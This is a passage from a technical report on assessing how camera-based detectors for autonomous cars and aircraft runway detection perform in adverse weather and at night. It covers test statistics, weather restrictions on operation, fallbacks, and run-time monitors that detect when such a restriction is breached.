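| Clear | 3,563 | 0.682 | 4,242 | 55% |
| Fog | 490 | 0.688 | 238 | 45% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.517 | 1,826 | 42% |
| Snow | 496 | 0.516 | 778 | 47% |
| Night | 487 | 0.317 | 829 | 36% |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, which lost between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather average precision.

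In fog, the detector found a smaller share of the people, even though its average precision rose slightly. The average gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, and a higher score for buses more than offset the lower score for people. The foggy images contain only 23 buses, of which the detector found 19. Anyone deciding whether a car may rely on this detector for pedestrians in fog needs the figure for people. Small samples can also exaggerate a loss, as may have happened with trucks at night, where average precision fell by 91% but the images contain only 22 trucks.

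Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the environment alone. Their design cannot support that, because the country and the camera changed together with the weather. A cleaner comparison takes the clear images from the same collection as the foggy ones. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, did this at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, with a model that labels every pixel. One version learned from clear ACDC images and no bad-weather images. Another learned from ACDC images of all conditions. The scores are average overlap, in percent, on real images:

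| Test slice | Trained on clear images only | Trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| Fog | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Snow | 77.0 | 82.5 |
| Night | 57.8 | 62.1 |

The right-hand column helps separate two explanations for a low score. A model may do badly at night because it never trained on night images, or because night images contain less information. The clear-weather model lost 20.8 points between day and night, and training on real night images recovered only 4.3 of them, so filling the gap in the training set would have left most of the night loss. In snow, the model lost little compared with clear weather, yet training on snow images added 5.6 points.

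Fog again scored higher than clear weather, even though the clear-weather model had never trained on fog, probably because of what the images contain. Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that foggy images contain fewer objects because fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the streets. A slice with emptier streets can be easier overall even if fog makes each object harder to see. A slice labelled "fog" also needs a visibility distance in metres before it can support a claim about fog with 200 metres of visibility.

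Mohamed and Huang tested whether training a detector on simulated fog helps it in real fog. They added fog to 270,000 clear street images, using the contrast formula given earlier in this report and an estimated distance for every pixel. They trained one detector on the clear originals, one on fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and one on fog of varying density. In simulated fog with a visibility of 150 metres, both fog-trained detectors reached a mean average precision of 0.319, against 0.264 for the clear-trained one. On 1,140 real foggy images, the clear-trained detector scored highest, at 0.065, while the fog-trained ones scored 0.063 and 0.059.

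All three detectors scored very low on the real images, and fog may not be the main reason. Those images came from a different collection, taken in other places with another camera. A detector trained on part of that collection reached 0.255 on the rest. But all three detectors were tested on the same foggy images, and training on simulated fog did not help the two that had it.

Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog also looked convincing. In 440 comparisons with fog from an older method, 22 viewers preferred the new fog 93% of the time. But detectors performed about equally well whichever of the two they trained on before training on real fog. A developer who approves a simulator's fog because it looks right is relying on a judgement that did not predict detection performance here.

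Measured losses also go out of date. *Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Kerim, Chamone and colleagues, 2022) tested a pixel-labelling model trained on clear street images. It scored 0.78 in clear weather, 0.46 in fog, 0.41 in rain, 0.36 in snow and 0.17 at night. Three years later, the clear-weather model at Bosch scored 0.58 at night. The two tests used different sets of classes, and the Bosch model was trained on clear images from the test collection, so newer architecture explains only part of the improvement. Even so, the 2022 losses can't be assumed to apply to a current model, nor one version's losses to the next.

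### From a score to a claim

A usable claim specifies a condition, a miss rate and a level of confidence. For example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of runways at night, within 3 nautical miles, at airports with working lamps. It takes several steps to get from a test score to such a claim.

The score must come from the right slice. Take a detector that finds 99% of runways by day and 70% at night, and a test set in which 90% of the images show day:

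$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 96.1\%$$

This detector would pass a requirement of 95% overall, although it misses three in ten runways at night. The average also depends on the mix of images. If 40% of winter landings are at night, the same detector finds 87.4% of runways. The figures for each condition do not change with the season, so a performance claim should be based on them.

The slice must also be large enough. Suppose the detector faces $n$ independent night scenes and finds the runway in all of them. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. When that chance falls below 5%, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is lower than $p$. The number of scenes needed is therefore

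$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 7%, a developer needs 42 test scenes with no misses. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Both figures are roughly three divided by the miss rate. Allowing one miss raises them to 66 and 4,742 scenes. The developer has to fix the number of scenes before testing starts, because adding scenes until the result looks good invalidates the claim of 95% confidence.

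The formula assumes independent scenes, and video frames are not independent. If the detector misses a runway in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, a fraction of a second later. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. For $N$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, with a correlation $\rho$ between the results within a clip,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

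If 10,000 frames come from 100 clips, so that $m$ is 100, and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 50.5 and the frames are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. If the system misses nothing in them, they support a miss rate below about 1.5%. Treating the frames as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, a fiftieth of that.

Longer clips barely help. With a correlation of 0.5, a clip of any length provides no more information than two independent frames. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, the developer would need about 1,500 clips of 100 frames. The correlation is hard to estimate because a test without misses provides no evidence about whether misses cluster. A cautious developer therefore assumes a correlation of 1 and counts each clip as a single independent frame.

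By that count, the footage from Skavsta amounts to ten landings. Ten independent landings without a miss would support a claim that the miss rate is below 26%, but only at Skavsta in the weather of those ten days. The pedestrian results of Mahin and colleagues also depend on how many observations are independent. The share of people detected fell from 55% in clear weather to 45% in fog, which is statistically significant if all 238 people in the foggy images count as independent. But several people may share an image or a stretch of road, and if the 238 were equivalent to fewer than about 100 independent observations, the difference would no longer be significant.

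The claim should also state the confidence cut-off. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preprint on work still in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear daytime images to choose a cut-off at which a detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects with the same cut-off. Choosing a new cut-off from night images brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A car that braked for each of these would be useless, so a claim about misses should also state a limit on false alarms.

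### Why theory seldom supplies the missing number

It would save a lot of driving and flying if mathematics could turn a clear-weather miss rate into a limit for fog. The best-known attempt is a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It underlies much of the research on domain adaptation, which is training meant to make a model learned on one kind of image work on another. For a model $h$ that answers yes or no, the theorem states

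$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the error rate on the covered condition, say clear weather, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the error rate on the missing one, say fog. Two models of the same family may disagree at different rates in clear weather and in fog. The distance $d$ is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models, so it runs from 0 to 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single model in the family could achieve.

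Engineers usually estimate $d$ by training a second model to tell the two kinds of image apart. If that model errs at a rate $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. Telling fog from sunshine is easy, so suppose it errs 1% of the time. Then $d$ is 1.96. For a detector with 1% error in clear weather, the theorem limits the error in fog to

$$0.01 + 0.98 + \lambda = 0.99 + \lambda$$

This is correct but useless, because the theorem has to hold for the worst case, in which the detector fails on exactly the images that look different, and almost every foggy image does.

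The term $\lambda$ causes a more basic difficulty. Estimating it takes labelled images of fog, and a developer who has those can simply count the misses. The developer also cannot assume that $\lambda$ is small. Domain adaptation often trains a model to ignore whatever distinguishes fog from clear air, which reduces $d$. But the model may also learn to ignore the faint edge of the runway in dense fog, in which case $\lambda$ grows and the developer cannot detect the increase from unlabelled images. The theorem is useful for designing training methods, which was much of its purpose, but it rarely yields a figure for a safety argument.

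Conformal risk control, which Taylor and colleagues used to choose their cut-off, has a similar limit. It guarantees the 20% only if the images in operation resemble a random draw from the same pool as the images used to set the cut-off. If the weather changes, the guarantee loosens by an amount that depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of conditions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Taylor and colleagues note that this amount is unknown in practice. Between day and night it must be close to its maximum, since hardly any image could belong to both.

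The remaining option is testing, but without real images of the condition there is nothing to count. With $n = 0$, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^0 = 1$ whatever the miss rate $p$, so the only upper limit on $p$ that the developer can state with confidence is 100%. An expert's estimate may be good, but the safety case should present it as opinion. A score from simulated fog is not a substitute for real testing unless somebody has shown that the simulator's scores track real ones in fog. Mohamed and Huang found that their simulator's scores did not even rank the detectors correctly.

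### Whether physics or a similar condition can fill the gap

Many engineers would find a rule against all extrapolation too strict. No two foggy mornings are alike, so every operation goes slightly beyond the tested conditions, and the rule would forbid them all. Fog also obeys known physical laws, so if a detector works in one fog, engineers ought to be able to infer something about how it will perform in the next.

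For the landing approach, a developer with good results from real mist might argue that the detector will also cope with denser fog at short range. The share of contrast that survives mist or fog depends only on distance divided by visibility. A runway 1,750 metres away in mist with 5,000 metres of visibility therefore keeps about 35% of its contrast, as does a runway 280 metres away in fog with 800 metres of visibility. In the camera described earlier, the distant runway is about 23 pixels wide and the near one about 140, so the near one should be easier to find.

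The reasoning is sound, but it covers only contrast. Dense fog often comes with a wet runway, drops on the lens and halos around lit lamps, and it can be patchy enough to hide half the runway. Mohamed and Huang's experiment is a fair test of an argument from contrast alone, because they simulated their fog with the same formula. Detectors that had learned to handle the formula's effect on contrast had no advantage in real fog. The formula may well have described contrast correctly, while something else in the real images mattered more.

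Inferring performance from a similar condition has a mixed record too. Barbato and colleagues trained models on one simulated condition and tested them on the others. On simulated fog, the model trained on rain scored 27.8, compared with 10.3 for the one trained on clear days and 63.7 for the one trained on fog. Training on rain thus closed only about a third of the gap between training on clear days and training on fog. Training on fog closed about a fifth of the corresponding gap on rain. Nobody could have worked out either fraction from how similar rain and fog look. Both results also come from a simulator, where conditions differ less than they do outdoors.

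Physical reasoning is much stronger as grounds for restricting a system than for permitting its use. By the earlier fog calculation, almost no light from a runway 6,000 metres away reaches the camera when visibility is 1,000 metres, so no test flight is needed before forbidding reliance on the camera at that distance and visibility.

Test results can sometimes support permission to operate in an untested condition that lies between two tested ones. Suppose a detector found the runway in each of 300 independent real approaches at a visibility of 2,000 metres, and in another 300 at 5,000 metres. Each result supports a miss rate below 1%. More fog should not make a runway easier to see, so the developer can reasonably assume the same limit at 3,000 metres, provided that the airports, the light and the state of the runway stay within what the tests covered. The tests don't support any limit on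 the miss rate at 1,500 metres, because visibility there is worse than in any of the approaches.

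## Turning a missing condition into an operating restriction

If no test supports an estimate of the detector's miss rate in fog, the developer can prohibit operation in fog, allow it only at lower speed, put a person in charge, add another sensor, or collect the missing evidence. Prohibiting operation is usually quickest because it requires only a way to recognise fog, not knowledge of how the detector performs in it. However, the operator loses every trip or landing that fog prevents.

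### What the other options need

Driving more slowly shortens the distance at which a car has to detect a pedestrian. A car that starts to brake after one second and slows by 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 154 metres to stop from 70 mph, and about 58 metres from 40 mph. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) uses these speeds to illustrate a weather-dependent limit of 70 mph in dry conditions and 40 mph in rain. A pedestrian at 58 metres looks more than two and a half times as tall as one at 154 metres, which makes detection easier, and a collision at lower speed does less harm. But the developer still needs a miss rate for pedestrians at 58 metres in rain, and cannot measure it without faithful images of rain. Aircraft cannot use this option, because a wing needs a minimum speed to produce enough lift.

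Radar works much better in fog than a camera does, so it is an obvious addition. Suppose a car brakes whenever either sensor detects a pedestrian, and the two fail independently. If the camera misses 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and the radar misses 2%, the pair misses 0.1%. In untested fog, the camera could miss up to 100%, so the pair could miss up to 2%, the same as the radar alone. The developer must therefore test in fog that the radar can detect pedestrians adequately on its own.

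A person can take over if they can see what the camera might miss and have time to act. A driver in dense fog may have neither the visibility nor the time. A pilot is often better able to take over, because other instruments can guide the landing.

Collecting evidence avoids these compromises but takes longest, since showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent scenes without a miss. It makes most sense for conditions that are common in the intended operation. A developer can also combine the options by excluding fog now and collecting fog images while the system is restricted to clear weather.

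### From "bad weather" to a number

A rule against "bad weather" leaves each driver or pilot to decide what counts as bad. ISO calls for objective boundaries, and its environmental attributes include air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates and illumination. Khastgir's document, known as PAS 1883, was a forerunner of the ISO standard and gives units for most of these. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard. The definitions below come from the 2020 edition:

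| Vague wording | Measurable quantity | Definition or classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, mist | meteorological optical range, in metres | distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength |
| Heavy rain | millimetres per hour | light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100 |
| Heavy snowfall | visibility | light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Dark | illuminance, in lux | day above 2,000, night below 1 |
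| Low sun | degrees above the horizon, and direction | the developer sets the range |
| Cloudy | eighths of the sky | clear up to 1, overcast at 8 |
| Bad surface | a named state | icy, flooded, snow-covered, standing water, wet, contaminated |

A limit can be too loose even when it has units. A ban on night operation still permits dusk, because night begins only below 1 lux. A limit on the sun's elevation can exclude dusk too, and the operator can calculate the sun's elevation years ahead, whereas illuminance also depends on cloud. In the invented inventory earlier, there was no evidence of fidelity for images with the sun less than 10° above the horizon, so the matching restriction would require the sun to be at least 10° above the horizon.

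Rain limits need an averaging time as well as a rate. Suppose 2 mm/h falls for nine minutes and 60 mm/h for one minute. The ten-minute average is 7.8 mm/h, which satisfies a limit of 10 mm/h, yet the camera has operated in violent rain for a minute. Khastgir therefore requires the time and area over which the rate applies, and warns that the rain at the vehicle itself may be much heavier than the average.

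For aircraft, the height of the cloud base matters more than the share of sky covered. On a normal 3° approach, an aircraft 6,000 metres before the runway is about 330 metres above it. On the steepest path that Bougacha and colleagues allow, 5.2°, it is about 570 metres up. If the detector has to work from every permitted position, the cloud base must be above 570 metres.

A restriction can also describe weather either by its physical properties, such as the size of raindrops, or by its effects, such as visibility. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, notes that physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the sensor. But forecasts don't provide them, and past records lack the necessary detail. Visibility is more practical for a restriction, provided that someone has checked the detector in each kind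 of weather that reduces visibility, because snow and fog can reduce it equally and still look quite different in camera images.

### A visibility limit worked through

The test results in this example are invented. A runway detector has performed well on real images, all taken in good weather. In the haziest images, a runway 6 km away keeps 50% of the contrast it would have in perfectly clear air. The developer wants to know what visibility to require.

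By the fog formula used earlier, the share of contrast that remains at distance $d$ is

$$C = e^{-2.996\,d/V}$$

where $V$ is the meteorological optical range and 2.996 is a more exact value of the 3 used earlier. At 6 km, the formula gives:

| Visibility $V$ | Contrast remaining at 6 km |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 17% |
| 20 km | 41% |
| 26 km | 50% |
| 30 km | 55% |

Solving for 50% gives $V = 2.996 \times 6 / \ln 2$, or about 26 km. The tests therefore support using the detector at 6 km only when visibility is at least about 26 km. Visibility is lower than this on many days that a pilot would call clear. The limit is also awkward to apply because routine airport weather reports usually give any visibility from 10 km upwards as "10 km or more".

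The developer might prefer to let the detector start work later in the approach, but none of the tests covered that option in 10 km visibility. At that visibility, a runway keeps 50% of its contrast at a distance of 2.3 km, where it also looks larger than at 6 km. On the haziest test day, the runway still had 77% of its contrast at 2.3 km. Inferring good performance at 50% would mean arguing from contrast alone, which is incomplete for the reasons given in the previous section. A few hundred real approaches in 10 km visibility could show whether the detector works in those conditions, and they would be much easier to arrange than approaches in fog.

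An instrument beside the runway measures the air near the ground, but the camera views the runway through several hundred metres of atmosphere. That air may contain a layer of haze that neither the instrument's reading nor the formula accounts for. The formula also uses the same clear-air contrast for every runway. If a pale runway in a desert has only 60% of the test runways' clear-air contrast, it needs a visibility of about 99 km to look as distinct at 6 km as the runways in the haziest test images. Because the formula covers only contrast, the restriction needs separate limits for rain, sun and the state of the runway.

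### Margins and fallback

The 26 km limit applies to the true visibility throughout the approach, but the crew has only a reading taken beforehand. If the instrument can read 10% too high and visibility can fall by 2 km during the approach, the reading must be at least (26 + 2) × 1.1, or about 31 km. If readings fluctuated around that value, the system would switch on and off repeatedly. Requiring a higher reading, perhaps 34 km, to switch back on prevents this.

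Limits on position also need margins, because small position differences between simulators can put an aircraft near the edge of the approach cone inside it in one simulator and outside it in another. The "extended ODD" of Bougacha and colleagues adds a tolerance band around the cone and gives runways seen from that band a separate label. A developer can use these images to check that the detector does not fail abruptly at the boundary.

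A limit may also change during an approach. Bougacha and colleagues allow the aircraft to tilt up to 30° to either side when it is more than 4,500 metres from the runway, 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10° closer in. An aircraft tilted by 20° at 5,000 metres is within the limits, but at 70 metres per second it has about seven seconds to reduce its tilt to 15°. The restriction therefore has to account for the aircraft's path as well as its current position.

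Connected Places Catapult suggests restricting a highly automated vehicle only by conditions that somebody can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. Daylight and road type qualify, but the absence of overtaking vehicles on a motorway does not, because another car may overtake at any moment. Fog falls in between because forecasts often predict it, but patches can form without warning.

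The system needs a fallback when it nears an operating limit. ISO uses the term minimal risk manoeuvre for an action that brings the vehicle to a safer state, typically a stop. Khastgir also mentions switching to a reduced mode of operation or asking the driver to take over. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its usual fallback is to abandon the landing, climb away, and then use other guidance or fly to another airport. It must carry enough fuel to do this.

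A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. If a car enters fog and has to use its camera to find a safe place to stop, it relies on the detector in the condition that the restriction excludes. Either the car must finish the manoeuvre while visibility is still within the limit, or the fallback must use sensors that have passed tests in fog. ISO considers it important to test vehicles outside their ODD as well as inside it, and fallback manoeuvres are a strong reason to do so.

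### Lists of permitted and forbidden conditions

A restriction can list the conditions in which the system may operate, or those in which it may not. Connected Places Catapult calls the first kind "restrictive" and the second "permissive", then swaps the two terms in one of its own examples, so plain names are safer. The choice matters most for conditions that nobody listed:

| Condition | List of permitted conditions | List of forbidden conditions |
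|---|---|---|
| On the list | allowed | forbidden |
| Not on the list, but in the agreed vocabulary | forbidden | allowed |
| Not in the vocabulary at all | forbidden | undefined |

If a runway detector is forbidden only in fog, rain, snow and at night, a pilot may still use it to land when smoke from a forest fire drifts across the airport. A list of permitted conditions is safer here, because nobody may use the detector in smoke unless smoke is on the list.

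Permitted lists have their own weakness if they contain only numerical ranges, because they can miss conditions that those ranges don't measure. Suppose a list allows visibility above 31 km, a high sun and a dry runway. If a maintenance crew has covered half the runway markings with sheeting, every number can still be within its range. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for the car industry, accepts in its OpenODD concept paper that no list of attributes can be complete, though it requires a sharp yes-or-no boundary for every attribute on the list. Connected Places Catapult proposes adding an "other" entry in each category, which a developer can explicitly forbid. The rule would then exclude the sheeting, but somebody would still have to notice it.

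Changes to the vocabulary can alter a restriction without anyone editing it. If a new version of a standard extends "heavy rain" to higher rates, a system approved for heavy rain is then approved for rain in which nobody tested it. If the new version adds "standing water", a list of forbidden conditions allows it by default. A list of permitted conditions excludes it, but a test team that selects its scenarios from that list will then leave out standing water even if cars still encounter it. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each ODD description to one version of the vocabulary.

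Khastgir reproduces an example from the Capri project, which trialled automated vehicles off-road at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The text version permits rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s, light and moderate snowfall, and operation by day and night. It does not mention fog. If the text lists all permitted conditions, fog is forbidden, but a reader could easily assume it is allowed, because moderate snowfall may reduce visibility to 500 metres. The checklist version permits lying snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text version sets no depth limit for either, so an operator who reads only the text would follow a looser rule.

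Khastgir gives no reason for Capri's limits, so they cannot be traced to gaps in simulation. The LARD runway datasets are restricted to good weather, and simulation limits are a stated reason, but this restriction defines research tasks and does not govern aircraft in service.

For the invented runway detector, the complete restriction might read: *The detector may guide a landing only if measured visibility is at least 31 km, the sun is at least 10° above the horizon, the cloud base is at least 600 metres above the runway, there is no precipitation, and the runway is dry, fully visible and normally marked. All other conditions are forbidden.*

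### Setting limits by risk

A blanket ban treats a motorway and a school street alike, although the same rate of missed pedestrians has very different consequences on each. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020), an MIT thesis, noted the lack of a clear standard or systematic process for determining an ODD and proposed a risk-based framework.

Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) describe one such method in detail in *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, a patent filing. They criticise the usual practice, in which a company chooses an area for business reasons, tests its cars there with safety drivers, and then claims the whole area as the ODD however often the drivers had to intervene. Their alternative calculates a risk for each combination of route and weather:

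$$\text{risk} = \sum_i S_i \, E_i \, L_i$$

For each type of object $i$, $S_i$ is the loss if the car fails to react properly, $E_i$ is how often the car meets such an object, and $L_i$ is the probability of failure. The ODD consists of all combinations whose risk is below a preset threshold. It might include one street in light rain but a nearby motorway only in dry weather.

The sum can hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose a missed pedestrian counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units. By day, a car meets 20 pedestrians on a route and has a one-in-a-million chance of missing each, so the risk is 20. At night it meets two and has a ten-in-a-million chance of missing each, so the risk is also 20. A threshold of 25 permits both, although the car is ten times as likely to miss each pedestrian at night. A separate limit on the failure probability in each condition would prevent this.

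For a missing condition, $L_i$ is unknown. If the developer sets it to 100%, the night-time risk rises to 2,000,000 and the method excludes night. But Lee and colleagues also allow test data from simulated weather changes. A simulator that renders fog badly could then produce a low $L_i$, and readers could not tell from the final risk figure where it came from. The method is useful for deciding which well-tested conditions to permit, but it cannot replace the tests. Later work, such as *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), combines risk analysis with the ODD while the system is running.

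### What a restriction costs

To estimate the cost, an operator compares the limits with past weather at the times of the planned trips or landings. Here is an invented record of 10,000 planned landings:

| | Visibility limit 31 km | Visibility limit 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Sun too low, or night | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Otherwise, visibility too low | 3,100 | 700 |
| Otherwise, rain or a wet runway | 400 | 700 |
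| Permitted | 2,700 | 4,800 |

Each landing appears in only one row, because adding separate totals for haze and rain would count some landings twice. Under the stricter limit, the detector is available for 27% of landings. Evidence supporting the 10 km limit would raise this to 48%, a gain the operator can weigh against the cost of the extra test flights. A real calculation may run into the reporting problem mentioned above, because the operator cannot tell how many of the landings recorded as "10 km or more" had 31 km.

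A weather restriction can disrupt a larger share of a road vehicle's trips than the share of time the weather is bad. Suppose showers last 15 minutes, begin at random, and together take up 5% of the time. A one-hour trip then has about a 22% chance of meeting one. If the car may not drive in rain, more than a fifth of its one-hour trips end early or require a fallback.

Figures like these support the objection that narrow restrictions make a system useless. An airline would gain little from a detector that works only on clear days, when pilots can see the runway anyway. The stronger part of the objection is that each time the system reaches a limit, a driver may have to take over in fog or heavy rain after a long period with little to do. Lee and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that safety drivers can fill such gaps: drivers may not realise the system is failing until a crash is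 imminent, they lose concentration over time, and their knowledge of what the system can do becomes outdated with each software update.

Lee and colleagues propose alerting the driver when the car is likely to leave its ODD, so that drivers don't have to remember complicated, changing rules. For simpler driver-assistance systems, Khastgir recommends preventing drivers from switching on a feature outside its permitted conditions. Both measures help, but neither makes a sudden handover in fog safe. Where the weather is predictable, the operator should apply the restriction before departure, or before the approach begins, so that the person in charge is already driving or flying when conditions get worse.

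If too few trips remain after that, the system is not yet ready for the service the operator had in mind. The operator can gather better evidence, choose a place with better weather, or wait. Low availability is a good reason to test the detector in fog, but it doesn't indicate how many runways or pedestrians the detector would miss there.

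## Detecting in operation that a restriction is being broken

The hypothetical runway detector must not be used when visibility is below 31 km, but it processes every image the camera delivers, whatever the weather. If the aircraft flies into haze halfway down the approach, the detector keeps drawing boxes, some of which may be correct. The restriction protects the passengers only if a person or a device detects the haze in time to act.

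A run-time monitor is a device or program that detects when a vision system is breaking an operating restriction. It can measure the weather, compare the camera image with the training images, or check the detector's results for signs of trouble.

### Measuring the condition itself

A weather monitor takes a reading, converts it into the units of the restriction, allows for measurement error, and compares the result with the limit. If the result is outside the limit, the system starts the fallback described in the previous section. The reading never passes through the trained model, so flaws in the training images cannot affect it.

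For the runway restriction, the operator would need these sources:

| Limit | What can reveal a breach | What it may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility at least 31 km | an instrument at the airport | haze higher up on the approach |
| Sun at least 10° above the horizon | a clock and the aircraft's position | almost nothing |
| Cloud base at least 600 m | a laser instrument at the airport | lower cloud a few kilometres away |
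| No precipitation | airport report, pilot | a shower that began after the report |
| Dry runway | inspection by airport staff | water since the last inspection |
| Runway fully visible and normally marked | notices to pilots, the pilot's own eyes | sheeting that nobody reported |

Breaches of a visibility restriction are harder to detect than breaches of a restriction on the sun. As noted earlier, an operator cannot confirm 31 km visibility from routine airport reports, and so has to install an instrument that measures greater distances. Whoever writes a restriction should check what the available instruments can measure before setting its limit.

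Weather reports also go out of date. If an airport issues one every half hour and a fog bank drifts at 3 metres per second, the bank can move 5.4 km between reports.

A car's own sensors measure conditions where the car is, but not always in the units the restriction uses. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much comes back, which falls when drops on the outside let some of it escape. It responds to water on the glass, so spray from a lorry can trigger it on a dry day, and it doesn't measure rainfall in millimetres per hour. This is a defect if the restriction limits rainfall, but if the simulator's fault was that it left drops off the lens, water on the glass is the better quantity to limit.

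### Comparing the image with the training images

An out-of-distribution detector examines the camera image, so it needs no weather instrument, and raises an alarm if the image is unlike those used in training. A common design is the autoencoder, a network in which one half compresses the image into a much smaller set of numbers and the other half tries to rebuild the image from them. Training makes the rebuilt copies of the training images as accurate as possible. The network should rebuild an unfamiliar image less accurately, so the program averages the squared difference between original and copy over all pixels and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

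Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, put an autoencoder into a pedestrian emergency brake. SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator that runs only in a driving simulator, and all its training images come from that simulator. Its ODD is deliberately tiny: an empty country road in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. The system works in this order:

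1. The radar detects an object, and a program calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the pedestrian detector examines the latest camera image.
3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules then rejects physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes.

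The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for a traffic cone or another harmless object. Borg and colleagues judged this hazard very difficult for a driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. An alarm from the autoencoder therefore cancels the braking.

This arrangement would not enforce the clear-weather restriction. If the car drives into fog and the detector misses a pedestrian, the sequence ends at the second step and the autoencoder never runs. If the detector finds the pedestrian but the autoencoder flags the image because of the fog, the car fails to brake for a real person. No other component in SMIRK measures weather or light, so nothing in the car checks the clear-weather limit, and the user is responsible for observing it.

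Moving the autoencoder to the start to avoid this problem would make it much worse at rejecting wrong objects, because its error would be averaged over the whole frame. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels with a 45-degree angle of view. An object the size of an adult, 50 metres away, is about 31 pixels high and 9 wide, which is less than 0.1% of the frame. The errors in the next table are invented, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Borg and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.004 for their autoencoder.

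| What the autoencoder receives | Average squared error | Alarm at 0.004? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, normal scene | 0.0020 | no |
| Whole frame, wrong object with an error of 0.1 | 0.0021 | no |
| Whole frame after nightfall, every pixel off by 0.1 | 0.0100 | yes |
| Crop half filled by the wrong object | 0.0510 | yes |

An autoencoder that checks whole frames can be expected to detect nightfall or heavy fog, which change every pixel, but to miss a cone in the road. One that checks crops around detected objects can reject the cone, but it has nothing to check until the detector has found something. The autoencoder in SMIRK seems to check crops. It compresses its input by 96.66%, to 1,024 numbers, which implies an input of about 30,700 numbers, far fewer than the 1.08 million in a full colour frame.

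Borg and colleagues use the autoencoder only for objects at least 10 metres away, because its results on close-up images were "highly unreliable". At 70 km/h the car covers 10 metres in half a second, so it should usually have started braking before it gets that close. They also treat any object rejected once as rejected from then on, which they justify on the grounds that each scene contains only one object. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first frame, the car will not brake for that person.

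One out-of-distribution detector may therefore be unable to both enforce a weather limit and reject wrong objects. A developer who needs both should plan for two monitors with separate thresholds. Their alarms should also lead to different actions, because the system should end the operation safely in fog but should not brake for a cone.

### Checking the results

The detector's own confidence scores give some warning, because they tend to fall as images get harder. That would explain the extra misses at night in the tests by Taylor and colleagues. A monitor could track the average score over the last minute and raise an alarm when it drops.

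A vision system scores only the objects it detects, so its scores cannot reveal a missed pedestrian. When it draws no boxes on an image of a street, nobody may be there, or fog may be hiding somebody. A landing is easier to monitor because the crew knows from other navigation equipment that a runway lies ahead and roughly how far away it is, so failing to detect it signals a problem. The monitor can also compare the position calculated from the runway's corners with the position from satellite navigation, and stop the approach if they differ by more than a set amount.

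A car can get a similar check from a second sensor. Suppose the camera normally finds 97 of every 100 vehicles that the radar tracks within 80 metres. If it finds only 70 of the last 100, something is wrong with the camera's view. The monitor doesn't rely on a list of weather conditions, so it can catch problems nobody listed, such as smoke or a dirty lens. However, it works only when there are other vehicles to compare. On an empty road at night, the first sign of a problem may be that the camera misses a pedestrian.

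Checks that compare results also react late, because they reveal poor vision only after the camera has failed to detect something. A rain sensor can respond before the camera misses an object.

### Tuning a fog monitor on simulated fog

A developer without images of real fog may train the monitor on simulated fog. The restriction exists because the simulated fog is not trusted to match real fog, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the monitor works, just as it is for the detector. The monitor may miss real fog that is patchy or forms halos around lamps, and the detector then operates in a condition the restriction forbids.

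Recognising fog is easier than finding a pedestrian in it, and a monitor might be able to detect it from the loss of contrast alone, which simulators can reproduce roughly. I expect a crude fog alarm trained on simulated images to catch the densest fog. But the restriction usually sets a numerical limit, such as a visibility of 800 metres, and the developer has to know which alarm setting corresponds to that limit in real fog.

 

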